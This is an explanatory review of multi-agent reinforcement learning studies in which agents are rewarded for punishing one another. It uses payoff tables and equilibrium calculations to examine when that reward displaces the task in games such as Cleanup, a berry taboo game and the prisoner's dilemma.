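# Rewarding agents for punishing others in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how that reward can displace the task

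## What is a reward for punishing, and why would a designer add one?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. When the agents' interests partly conflict, the group often does badly because agents exploit one another or leave necessary work undone. One remedy, borrowed from the study of human societies, is to let agents punish each other. However, punishing usually lowers the punisher's own reward, so agents tend to stop doing it. Some designers have therefore added a reward for punishing. The agent then learns to maximise this reward together with the task reward, and behaviour that increases one can reduce the other.

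### Several learners in one environment

A single learning agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. The agent learns by changing its policy so that the return, the sum of rewards still to come, goes up on average. Rewards far in the future usually count for less, because the algorithm multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 favours immediate rewards and a value near 1 favours later ones (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022, *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

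For several agents the usual model is the Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function per agent. Both the next state and the rewards depend on the joint action, meaning the full list of what all the agents do at that step. Agent $i$ tries to maximise the expected value of its own discounted return,

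$$G_i = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ the joint action. In most of the games that matter here, each agent also sees only part of the state, such as the squares around it on a grid.

The simplest way to train such a group is to have each agent run its own algorithm on its own experience and treat the others as part of the environment. Researchers call these agents independent learners. Because the others are learning too, the best policy for one agent shifts whenever the rest change theirs. An independent learner also doesn't represent that its actions affect what others learn. This is a serious handicap for punishment, which is meant to change what others learn.

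### A social dilemma in numbers

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do so. One example is the public goods game. With the values used in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), five agents each hold 1 point and decide whether to put it into a common pot. The pot triples and is split equally among all five, including any who didn't contribute. Each contributor gets back only 0.6 of the point it put in, so contributing loses it 0.4 points whatever the others do. Yet if all five contribute, each gains 2 points, and if nobody does, each gains nothing. If only four contribute, the free-rider gains 2.4 points and the contributors gain 1.4 each.

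*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to games that unfold over time, where cooperating takes a whole policy rather than a single choice. Under its definition, each agent must get more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it cooperates alone. There must also be at least one of two temptations to defect: fear, where defecting yields more reward than being exploited when few others cooperate, or greed, where defecting yields more than cooperating when many others cooperate. The public goods game has both, since a lone contributor gets −0.4 instead of 0 and a lone free-rider gets 2.4 instead of 2.

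The game Cleanup has become a common test. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only while somebody removes waste from an aquifer some distance from the orchard. Each episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns nothing directly and keeps the cleaner away from the fruit, so an agent does best by waiting among the trees while others clean. No agent eats if they all wait, and ordinary independent learners did not learn to avoid this outcome.

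### Why punishment works, and why agents stop doing it

A fine can make contributing the better choice. Suppose that each of the other four agents in the public goods game fines a non-contributor $\delta$. An agent that keeps its point then loses $4\delta$, so contributing is better once $4\delta$ exceeds 0.4, or $\delta$ exceeds 0.1. Tang and colleagues derived this threshold and then ran the game with agents that punish according to a built-in rule, so punishment was assured. The agents cooperated fully at every fine of 0.3 or more, even when the punisher lost as much as 1.4 by imposing it. At a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only when the punisher lost 0.4 or less.

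Without such a rule, somebody has to choose to punish. Suppose a fine of 0.7 also costs the punisher 0.7, as Tang and colleagues set it for this game. One fine outweighs the 0.4 that the free-rider saves. If the free-rider starts contributing, each of the other four agents gains 0.6 per round, but only the agent that imposed the fine has paid for it. Each of the four therefore does best if one of the other three punishes. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, a 2014 paper on the evolution of cooperation, likens the sanctioning system to forests and grazing lands because it is a public good and just as open to exploitation. An agent can contribute to the pot and still leave the punishing to others. When punishing is costly, this second-order free-rider problem leads to too little punishment.

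*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) concludes that, without added incentives, second-order free-riders prevail over punishers and the threat of sanctions disappears. It allows that spatial structure in a population may be enough to prevent this.

In the version of Cleanup used in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), for example, each of the five agents has a fining beam. An agent that fires it loses 1 point, the value of one apple, and any agent it hits loses 50. The punisher gains nothing at the time, and aiming uses steps it could spend eating. It gains later only if the target starts cleaning, new apples grow, and the punisher reaches them before the others do. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, the punisher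 would need almost three extra apples 100 steps later to make up for one shot. Much of the target's learning also takes effect in later episodes, where the punisher's algorithm cannot credit the improvement to the shot that caused it.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents in a berry-gathering game with a similar beam. In the condition where using the beam could only lose them points, the agents quickly learned not to use it.

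*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) reviews several ways human groups get around the problem. A group can punish those who fail to punish, but then someone must punish those who fail to do that, and so on without end. It can fund a central enforcer in advance. Punishers can earn a good reputation, which attracts better partners. Or the group can reward punishers directly, for instance by letting them take resources from the agents they punish. The last option is especially convenient for a designer of learning agents, because it requires only one more term in the reward.

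### Four kinds of punishment term

With that term included, the quantity from which agent $i$ learns at each step is

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + p_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the environment reward from the task itself, and $p_i$ is whatever agent $i$ gains or loses by punishing others. Any fines it receives from other agents are counted separately. The term $p_i$ can be positive or negative, and its points can come from different sources.

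The reward for punishing may be negative, as in Cleanup, where an agent loses 1 point for firing the beam. Tang and colleagues' own method also subtracts reward from the punisher and gives it no bonus.

The reward may be an internal bonus that the designer adds to the punishing agent's learning signal alone, without taking it from any other agent. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) add a fixed amount when an agent punishes behaviour that it has learned to predict the group would also punish, and deduct an amount when it punishes anything else. Hughes and colleagues created an incentive to punish indirectly, by making agents lose reward whenever others are ahead of them. In a five-player game with the strongest setting they report, each point of another agent's lead takes 1.25 points off an agent's reward, so fining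 the leader reduces this loss, although the formula has no term for punishment.

A third possibility is a bounty, a reward that the rules of the environment give for a successful punishment. In Köster and colleagues' game, an agent loses 20 points for using the beam but gains 35 if the target has eaten a forbidden berry, for a net gain of 15. This is a borderline case because the target also loses exactly 35 points. The researchers describe this as effectively moving reward from one agent to the other, with the 20 points for using the beam as a net loss to the group. Other bounties could add new reward without taking it from the target.

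Finally, the punishment term may transfer the fine to the punisher. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, pair agents and let each one choose which of its partner's actions to penalise. If the partner takes that action, the penalty is subtracted from the partner's reward and added to the punisher's. They chose this design to solve both dilemmas at once, by making defecting less attractive and punishing profitable.

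The table applies each term to a single fine of 0.7 points. In this example, the cost is 0.7, the bonus and the bounty are each 1, and punishing doesn't otherwise reduce the punisher's reward.

| Punishment term | Change in what the punisher learns from | Change in the punisher's actual points | Change in the target's points | Change in the group's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the punisher | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
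| Internal bonus | +1 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Bounty from the environment | +1 | +1 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Transfer from the target | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

The literature does not always distinguish an internal bonus from a transfer between agents. Vinitsky and colleagues call their internal bonus a "pseudoreward", while Tang and colleagues use "pseudo-rewards" for both a bonus of that kind and Schmid and colleagues' transfer. The word fits both because each is a reward the designer adds that is not part of the task's own score. But the incentives differ. If two agents punish each other at every step, transfers cancel out and neither gains, whereas the bonus in the table raises each agent's learning signal by 0.3 per step, so both are rewarded for punishing each other endlessly.

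These kinds of reward also differ in who would accept them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that added motives like these often come with no explanation of where the extra reward comes from, and that they "may not be rational to adopt" for self-interested, independent agents. The objection applies most strongly to the internal bonus. A laboratory that trains every agent in a simulation can give them whatever motives it likes. But if the agents have different owners, each owner would do better with an agent that doesn't punish and benefits from the order other owners' agents maintain. This is the second-order free-rider problem among owners. A transfer or a bounty avoids it because a selfish agent would take the money. But there must be some arrangement for making the payment, and Tang and colleagues call the assumption that punishing directly pays the punisher "clearly unrealistic".

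### When the added reward crowds out the task

An agent that earns points both for eating apples and for punishing may come to neglect the apples, and in some experiments agents have done so. Crowding out, in the sense used from here on, is the case in which agents given a reward for punishing earn less environment reward than the same kind of learners without it. If $E$ is the group's total environment reward per episode after training, the test is whether

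$$E_{\text{with punishment reward}} < E_{\text{without}}.$$

Learners with and without the reward should use the same learning algorithm, play the same game and train for the same amount of time. Ideally, the learners without the reward should still be able to punish, so that the comparison separates the effect of the reward from the effect of being able to punish. Tang and colleagues gave their independent learners a punishing action for this kind of comparison.

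Studies calculate $E$ differently. It must exclude the pseudo-reward, or agents could raise their score just by punishing, but whether to count fines is less clear. Tang and colleagues report the collective environment reward, which they define as the reward from the game before any punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues also leave out the bonus but count the losses of punished agents, reasoning that other agents impose these from outside. Köster and colleagues add up everything, including the penalty for using the beam. Under the second and third methods, a group's score can fall because its members fine each other heavily, even if they still do the task well. A drop directly indicates neglected work only under the first method.

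The test is also hard to meet, because independent learners tend to do badly in social dilemmas. Agents may spend much of their effort punishing for its own sake and still outscore them. In the public goods game, crowding out cannot occur if fines are left out of the score, because learners who never contribute already total 0, the lowest possible result. Crowding out can appear only in games where selfish learners earn something that an agent preoccupied with punishing would miss, such as coins or berries.

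## What happens when only the punishment of rule-breakers is paid?

In the berry-gathering game of Köster and colleagues, agents can lose a lot of reward by becoming preoccupied with punishing. Food is plentiful, so an agent that ignores the others earns a steady reward, and it gives up some of that reward if it chases them. Punishing is also well rewarded, with one correct hit earning almost as much as four berries. Yet groups rewarded for punishing ended up with more total reward than groups that were not, largely because the game rewards an agent only for hitting one that has broken a rule, and only once per offence.

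### A taboo on poisonous berries

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, published version, 2022) trained populations of 12 agents, each with its own neural network. Eight of the 12 play in each episode, which lasts 1,000 steps. Berries come in 24 colours, each berry is worth 4 points, and they grow back quickly enough that agents hardly compete for them. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it eats is worth 1 point instead of 4. By then it has eaten many other berries, so its learning algorithm has great difficulty identifying which one caused the loss.

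An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes marked, changing colour in the other agents' view but not in its own. Any agent that then hits it gains the net 15 points described earlier (35 less 20 for using the beam), and the mark disappears. An agent that hits an unmarked target just loses 20 points. The target loses 35 either way. The agents start out behaving randomly, with no concept of a rule, and have to learn from reward alone that hitting an agent that has changed colour earns points. The researchers compare this to medieval Iceland, where public assemblies declared offenders outlaws and any citizen could then take their property.

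The experiment had three conditions. With no rules, no berry causes a mark, so using the beam can only lose an agent points. With the "important rule", eating the poisonous berry causes a mark. With the "silly rule", eating either the poisonous berry or a second, harmless berry causes a mark. The researchers call a rule silly if it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, as with a convention about what colour to wear to a funeral. They trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules and five with no rules.

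### Agents learned to punish before they learned to comply

In all three conditions, agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, because each such hit lost them 20 points and earned nothing. They stopped fastest where there were no rules. Under either set of rules, hits on marked agents then became more frequent as agents learned to recognise the mark, approach the offender and aim. Agents began to avoid the forbidden berries only after that, and the number of punishments fell as they did so. Agents with no rules never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not decline.

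Agents can learn from a fine what they cannot learn from the poison, because the fine can come soon after they eat the berry. The fine is also large. An agent gains 4 points from a harmless forbidden berry but loses 35 if another agent punishes it, so eating the berry loses points on average once the chance of a fine exceeds about 11 per cent. An agent gives up very little by avoiding the berry when there are so many others.

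After the initial learning, groups under either set of rules collected more total reward than groups with none. The total already subtracts what agents lost through the beam. Groups with a bounty were still losing reward this way, while groups with no rules had almost stopped firing, so the groups with a bounty must have earned more from berries. By the test set out earlier, this is the opposite of crowding out. The comparison does not fully isolate the bounty, because the groups with no rules lacked the marks as well. Agents that saw marks but earned nothing for acting on them would probably have stopped punishing too, but the researchers did not train any.

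If compliance depends on earlier enforcement, populations that punish more at the start should suffer less from poison later. Köster and colleagues compared punishment in the first fifth of training with time spent poisoned in the second fifth. Across the 15 populations with the important rule, the correlation was −0.79 (p = 0.0004). With the silly rule it was −0.39 (p = 0.15), which could easily be chance. In an earlier manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) reported the silly-rule correlation as −0.5 (p = 0.057), also not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. They suggested that it was weaker because nearly all the populations with the silly rule punished a great deal early on, which left less variation in punishment to correlate with later poisoning.

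This correlation is hard to interpret because every agent in a population affects what the others do and learn, so the researchers also tested agents one at a time. They copied each agent at 20 points in training, switched off its learning and placed it in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. They then measured how long it took to eat the berry or shoot the agent, up to 30 steps. Populations whose agents were quicker to shoot early in training were slower to approach the poisonous berry later. The correlations were −0.86 (p < 0.0001) with the important rule and −0.46 (p = 0.085) with the silly rule. These tests show that agents had learned responses to the mark and the berry that carried over to an unfamiliar room. They do not establish causation, because the amount of early punishment still varied by chance between populations.

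### A second taboo that protects nobody

The silly rule comes closer to a controlled test, because the researchers decided which populations had it. It raises the number of berry types that cause a mark from one to two, so agents can collect a bounty for two kinds of offence. If the bounty drew agents away from foraging, groups with two taboos should have done worse than groups with one.

Early in training, these groups ate more forbidden berries and punished more than groups with one taboo, but both behaviors then fell faster. Later, the agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although there were twice as many around, and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues explain this by the way practice in punishing carries over from one rule to the other. Chasing and hitting an offender is the same task whichever berry the offender ate, whereas agents must learn to avoid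 each forbidden berry separately. A pointless rule therefore gives agents extra practice in punishing, and better enforcement makes the useful rule easier to learn.

The gain in total reward was temporary. The researchers divided training into ten periods and found that groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The 2021 manuscript by Köster and colleagues gives two possible reasons why the advantage did not last. Maintaining a pointless rule reduces reward, and agents may have avoided poison imprecisely, for instance by moving more slowly in general. A slower agent also eats fewer good berries. Punishment can therefore reduce work on the task by slowing the agents that try to avoid it, even if the agents that punish still seek food as much as before.

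In the 2020 preprint, Köster and colleagues also varied the game. They changed the number of players from six to ten, the number of berry types from 16 to 28, and the delay before the poison took effect from 50 to 150 steps. The silly rule's advantage tended to grow with the number of players and the difficulty of identifying the poison, but not steadily. Across group sizes, it was largest with eight players, the standard setting.

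### Why the bounty did not end foraging

A net gain of 15 points is large in this game. A healthy agent has to eat four berries to beat it, and a poisoned agent, at 1 point per berry, has to eat 16. Köster and colleagues themselves call the payment a "hefty reward". Agents nevertheless could not live off it, partly because mistakes are expensive. If a share $q$ of an agent's hits land on marked agents, its average gain per hit is

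$$15q - 20(1-q) = 35q - 20,$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. An agent that fires at whoever is nearby loses points unless most of its neighbours are marked. The researchers see these losses as a counterweight to indiscriminate punishing, and they consider the high cost of the beam important for keeping punishment from becoming too attractive. With a cost of 5 points and the same payment of 35, one marked target in seven would be enough to break even. They did not train agents with a cheaper beam, so the reasoning is sound but untested.

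The mark disappears after a hit, which further limits the reward from punishing. If two agents chase the same offender, the first to hit it gains 15 points, and the second loses 20 if it fires anyway. The number of rewarded hits in an episode can therefore never exceed the number of times agents become marked. Two agents also can't profit by taking turns as offender and punisher. The offender would gain 4 points from the berry and lose 35, and the punisher would gain 15, leaving the pair 16 points worse off. These limits are an important difference from designs in which an agent can profit from penalising any behaviour it chooses.

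Successful punishment also leaves fewer offenders to punish. As agents learn to avoid the forbidden berries, bounties become rare, and the agents that used to collect them must rely mainly on foraging for reward. A punisher could not preserve its bounties by letting offenders continue, since any of the six other agents in the episode could collect the bounty instead. The rise and fall of punishment during training is consistent with this account. Köster and colleagues used the same bounty throughout, so they did not test how large it would have to be to keep agents hunting despite these limits.

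Even when a punishment is correct, the group loses 20 points, the equivalent of five berries. A poisoned agent gets 1 point per berry instead of 4, so a correct punishment makes up for that loss only if it prevents a poisoning that would have lowered the value of at least seven berries. When an agent punishes another that has broken no rule (misdirected punishment), the group loses 55 points.

In the preprint, some populations with only the important rule learned to punish accurately and then relapsed into hitting many unmarked agents. No population that also had the silly rule did so. The reward for punishing rule-breakers does not explain the relapses, since each of these hits lost the agent 20 points. Köster and colleagues noted that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning, and suggested that practice with a second taboo may have made accurate punishment more stable.

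### A smaller profit in a social dilemma

Individual and group interests don't conflict in the berry game, apart from the reward an agent gives up to punish others, because an agent that eats poison mainly harms itself. Dasgupta and Musolesi raise this as a limitation, and their own experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which a selfish choice harms the partner. In the first version of their paper, each of two players earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 points and its partner earns none. A player therefore earns 1 extra point by defecting, whatever its partner does.

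Five agents play ten rounds per episode for 2,000 episodes. Under direct punishment, each player decides after a round whether to punish its own partner. Under third-party punishment, agents that took no part in the round decide whether to punish the players. Some designs use both. Each agent has a public reputation, which rises by 1 when it cooperates, falls by 1 when it defects, rises by 2 when it punishes a defector and falls by 3 when it punishes a cooperator. In half of the designs, agents choose their partners at the start of each episode based on these reputations. A chosen agent cannot refuse, so popular agents play more rounds and have more chances to earn reward. The experiment tests whether these extra chances make up for what agents lose by punishing.

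A punisher loses 10 points and its target loses 3. The 2025 journal version compares two schemes for rewarding what Dasgupta and Musolesi call just punishment, the punishment of a defector. The punisher gets 7 points under Scheme 1, for a net loss of 3, and 12 under Scheme 2, for a net gain of 2. Neither scheme rewards punishing a cooperator. The table shows these amounts beside those of the berry game and includes the points given to punishers in the group's reward.

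| Punishment | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry game, marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Berry game, unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, defector, Scheme 1 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, defector, Scheme 2 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperator, either scheme | −10 | −3 | −13 |

Both schemes fine defectors 3 points and differ only in whether anyone has a reason to impose the fine. Defecting gains only 1 point, so under either scheme cooperation is the better choice once defectors face more than a one-in-three chance of a fine.

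Under Scheme 1, no agent learned to punish and every population converged to defection. This happened with direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, with or without partner selection. Under Scheme 2, every population converged to cooperation. Changing the payment by 5 points, which turned punishing from a small loss into a small profit, therefore decided the outcome. The experiment did not include any payment between these two, so it does not show exactly how much an agent has to earn before it will punish.

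The failure of Scheme 1 also indicates that a good reputation did not substitute for payment. Even under Scheme 2, agents learned to choose cooperators as partners but did not learn to prefer punishers in general, so punishing did not reliably attract partners. The agents' design may have contributed, because the network that decided whether to punish received only what the two players had just done, not anyone's reputation, and would have had trouble connecting a punishment with extra partners in a later episode. However, cooperation got worse when the researchers added reputations to that network's input in separate tests.

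Unjust punishment, meaning punishment of cooperators, also developed differently under the two schemes. In Scheme 1, all remaining punishment eventually fell on defectors, but only because no cooperators were left. In Scheme 2, agents in populations with direct punishment often punished cooperators early on, which discouraged cooperation. From about episode 140, they began to punish defectors more because they had found it profitable, and they eventually punished only defectors. Cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. In populations with third-party punishment, cooperation spread sooner and reached a higher level, but agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators.

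Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that in the third-party case cooperation spread so fast that agents met too few defectors to learn which agents they would be rewarded for punishing. The relapses in the berry game may have a similar cause, since populations with one taboo also had fewer offenders to learn from. If so, when agents are rewarded only for punishing offenders, compliance removes the rewards that might draw them away from the task, but it also removes the examples from which they learn to punish accurately.

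These mistakes greatly reduced total reward. Populations with both kinds of punishment reached the highest level of cooperation in the fewest episodes, but they had the lowest total reward in Scheme 2 because they had twice as many opportunities to punish and continued to punish cooperators. Each such punishment reduces the group's total reward by 13 points, whereas two players who cooperate instead of defecting gain 4 points between them per round, so one mistake cancels the benefit of more than three rounds of cooperation. Populations with direct punishment and partner selection had the highest total reward because they punished least, even though about 10 per cent of their agents continued to defect. Paying agents to punish still raised both cooperation and total reward here.

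The reported totals also depend on how reward is counted. Dasgupta and Musolesi define societal reward as everything the population obtains, which would include the 12 points for punishing a defector. Only 3 of those points correspond to the target's loss, and the other 9 are new. Without the payment, punishing a defector would lower the group's total by 13 points instead of 1, so including it raises the totals most for populations that punish often. This does not undermine the result for direct punishment, because little punishment remained by the end.

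Punishing also could not take time away from the game. It has its own step after each round and its own neural network, so agents play the same number of rounds however often they punish. The berry game gives stronger evidence on whether a bounty makes agents neglect a task, because chasing takes up steps that an agent could use for eating.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what can happen when few defectors are left to punish. In populations with direct punishment but no partner selection, cooperation fluctuated after about episode 750. Agents punished less as defectors became scarce, and some took advantage by defecting again, which made punishment rewarding again. These cycles did not appear with partner selection, perhaps because agents preferred partners who cooperated, which left defectors with fewer chances to play.

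## What happens when an agent can profit from fining any behaviour?

In Köster and colleagues' berry game, an agent can profit only from punishing a marked offender. In Schmid and colleagues' penalty game, an agent can profit just as much from fining its partner for cooperating as for defecting. The agents in Schmid and colleagues' experiments still cooperated almost fully, even though the payoffs give each agent a reason to exploit a cooperative partner.

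### A fine that the punisher keeps

At each step, each agent in a pair picks a task action, cooperate or defect, and at the same time names one of those actions to penalise in its partner, or names neither. Write $e_i$ for agent $i$'s task action, $x_i$ for the action it penalises and $F$ for the size of the fine. Agent $i$'s choice of what to penalise then changes the two rewards as follows:

$$r_i' = r_i + F\,\delta_{x_i,e_j}, \qquad r_j' = r_j - F\,\delta_{x_i,e_j}.$$

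The symbol $\delta$ equals 1 if the partner took the penalised action and 0 if it did not. Agent $j$ can fine agent $i$ in the same way at the same step, so agent $i$'s full reward is

$$r_i + F\,\delta_{x_i,e_j} - F\,\delta_{x_j,e_i}.$$

An agent loses no points or time by fining, even when it guesses wrongly, so it never does better by not fining. This is how Schmid and colleagues avoid the second-order free-rider problem.

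Because the fines are transfers, the group's total reward always equals its environment reward. If the total falls, the agents must be cooperating less.

### Near-full cooperation among simple learners

Schmid and colleagues trained independent agents by tabular Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table of estimates of the long-run value of every action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of its best next action. With probability $\varepsilon$, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random; otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.0001 over 4,000 steps.

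In their two-player prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A lone defector earns 1.5 and its partner loses 0.5. Without fines, both agents ended up defecting in some of the 100 runs. With a fine of 2, they consistently learned to cooperate after about 500 steps, which earned them the highest combined score. Of the values the researchers tried, 2 worked best in this game and in two other dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

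They then trained groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public goods game in which the pot doubled instead of tripling. At every step, each agent could also fine a randomly chosen partner. Cooperation rose above 90 per cent in groups of every size, while groups without fines cooperated little and unsteadily. Fines ranged from 20 to 300 points, and larger ones led to more cooperation. It is unclear how large the fines were relative to the task, because the group totals in the paper's graphs far exceed what its payoff formula allows.

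In a further test with 16 agents, the researchers varied how many could fine others. Late in training, agents that could fine earned more than agents that could not, whatever the mix. As the number that could fine rose from 8 to 12, each extra one slightly reduced what these agents earned, but their return was highest when all 16 could fine.

### The agents that fined cooperators

Most agents did not fine cooperators, but a persistent minority did. Schmid and colleagues counted the choices of 64 agents over 25 runs with a fine of 160. Before about step 500, more and more agents defected while fining others for defecting. Most then switched to cooperating while still fining defection, and about 50 of the 64 did so for the rest of training. About 10 others cooperated and about 4 defected, and both groups fined cooperation.

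We can use these counts to estimate who gained from the fines, which the paper does not do. The table shows average points per agent per step, excluding the task reward and rounded to the nearest 5. It assumes each agent is equally likely to meet any of the other 63.

| Behaviour | Agents | Fines collected | Fines paid | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, fines defection | 50 | 10 | 35 | −25 |
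| Cooperates, fines cooperation | 10 | 150 | 35 | +115 |
| Defects, fines cooperation | 4 | 150 | 125 | +25 |

The 50 agents that enforced cooperation lost points on fines, and the 14 that fined cooperators gained those points. With only 4 defectors left, an agent that fines defection rarely meets one, while an agent that fines cooperation collects almost every time. By the same estimate, agents fined about 13 cooperators and 3 defectors at each step, so about four in five fines fell on cooperators.

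Cooperation survived because defectors still lost much more to fines than cooperators did. Only 14 agents would fine a cooperator, while 50 would fine a defector. But any of those 50 could have increased its reward from fines about fifteenfold by fining cooperators instead. If enough had switched, cooperators would have lost more than defectors.

### Why full cooperation is not stable on paper

The same incentive is easier to work out exactly for two players. The following calculation, which is not from Schmid and colleagues, uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and a fine of 2.

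Before fines, an agent always earns 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating. It earns 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.5 against a defector. Suppose both agents cooperate and fine defection. Each earns 1 and collects no fines. Either agent could earn 2 more by fining cooperation instead. If one did, its partner would do better to defect, which avoids the fine and gains 0.5. The first agent would then go back to fining defection, its partner would return to cooperating, and the cycle would start again.

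Full cooperation in a single round is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The round does have an equilibrium, in which both agents act at random. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent cooperates. Its partner earns $2q$ on average by fining cooperation and $2(1-q)$ by fining defection. If $q$ is above one half, the partner always fines cooperation, so the agent should defect. If $q$ is below one half, the partner always fines defection, so the agent should cooperate. An equilibrium is therefore possible only at $q = 0.5$.

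An agent will mix its actions like this only if cooperating and defecting are equally good. If its partner fines defection with probability $z$ and cooperation with probability $1-z$, the extra fines for defecting must exactly offset the gain of 0.5:

$$2z - 2(1-z) = 0.5, \qquad \text{so } z = 0.625.$$

Both agents are in the same position, so this is the only equilibrium. The four combinations of task actions are equally likely, and each agent's average task payoff is

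$$\frac{1 + 1.5 - 0.5 + 0}{4} = 0.5,$$

half of what it would earn under full cooperation. The fines an agent collects and pays cancel out on average.

When agents can profit from fining any action, they have an incentive to be unpredictable. As in the game of matching pennies, the punisher gains by guessing its partner's action, and the partner avoids the fine by being hard to guess. The partner must therefore randomise the same actions it uses to do the task, so fining can disrupt the task even though it takes no time away from it.

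Raising the fine $F$ above 0.5 does not increase cooperation, and agents still cooperate half the time. The probability of fining defection becomes $0.5 + 1/(4F)$, which approaches one half as the fine grows. A higher fine therefore reduces the payoff from cooperating as well as from defecting.

This equilibrium is still better than mutual defection, where both agents earn nothing, so it would not count as crowding out if learners without fines always defected. In the version of Stag Hunt that Schmid and colleagues used, however, full cooperation is already stable without fines, because each agent earns 4 if both cooperate and only 3 if it defects against a cooperator. If agents can fine any action for 2 points, an agent facing a fine for cooperating does better to defect, since 3 is more than 4 − 2. The only equilibrium again has both agents cooperating half the time, so by this calculation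 the fine would destroy cooperation that agents could maintain without it and reduce the average task payoff from 4 to 2.

The learners did not behave this way. Q-learners in Stag Hunt came close to the maximum even without fines, and Schmid and colleagues report that fines increased cooperation in every experiment.

### Why the learners cooperated anyway

Schmid and colleagues also found signs of the instability when they analysed the prisoner's dilemma with *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019), a method for comparing strategies in games. It models populations in which everyone plays the same fixed strategy until a rare mutant appears and perhaps takes over, and it calculates how much time the populations spend on each strategy. Without fines, they spent all their time on defection. With fines, they cycled among strategies, some of them cooperative, and never settled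 on one. The analysis covers only fixed strategies, so these cycles are compatible with the random equilibrium calculated above.

Schmid and colleagues suggest that learning may have settled on cooperation anyway because the agents explored less and less. This is plausible. If both agents cooperate and fine defection, each earns 1 point per step, which has a long-run value of 10 at the discount factor of 0.9 used in the study. An agent that fines cooperation once, then returns to the old pattern, earns 3 points at that step, for a total value of 12. But with a learning rate of 0.2, each try moves the agent's estimate only a fifth of the way towards 12, so an estimate that started at 0 would pass 10 only on the ninth try. At the final exploration rate, an agent with six possible actions would try this one about once in 60,000 steps, and training lasted only 4,000, so the agent would almost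 never find out that it could earn more.

Research on Q-learners without fines supports this explanation. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) found that agents with no memory of earlier steps, like those in the two-player penalty game, can cooperate much of the time even though defecting always earns more. When both agents start defecting, each soon learns that mutual defection earns little. Neither cooperates often enough to update its estimate of what cooperating earns, which still reflects the time when its partner cooperated. Cooperating therefore looks better than it is, and both agents return to it.

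Banchio and Mantegazza also calculated the exploration rate above which agents always end up defecting, using a continuous-time approximation in which both agents start with the same estimates. Their game includes the prisoner's dilemma used by Schmid and colleagues as a special case, apart from 2 extra points in every payoff. For that case, their formula gives a critical rate of about 42 per cent. Below it, agents can cooperate at least half the time, depending on their initial estimates. This may be why even the learners without fines did not always defect. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (2023)* shows that agents that do remember the previous step move from constant defection to a cooperative policy with high probability, given small learning steps and little exploration.

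Neither result covers agents that can fine each other, and the reported exploration schedule is hard to reconcile with the reported cooperation. If exploration fell in a straight line, as Schmid and colleagues describe, agents at step 500 would still have been choosing at random about 88 per cent of the time, when cooperation was supposedly complete. Either exploration must have fallen faster, or the reported returns must leave out random choices. A run with constant exploration would test whether falling exploration protects cooperation. If it does, agents that keep trying every action should eventually discover that they can profit from fining cooperators.

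Memory could also protect cooperation. The equilibrium above is for a single round, and agents that remember earlier rounds could retaliate against a partner that fines cooperation. The two-player learners had no memory, so they could not retaliate in this way. In the larger groups, agents knew only what share of the group had cooperated at the previous step, so they could not single out the agents that had fined them.

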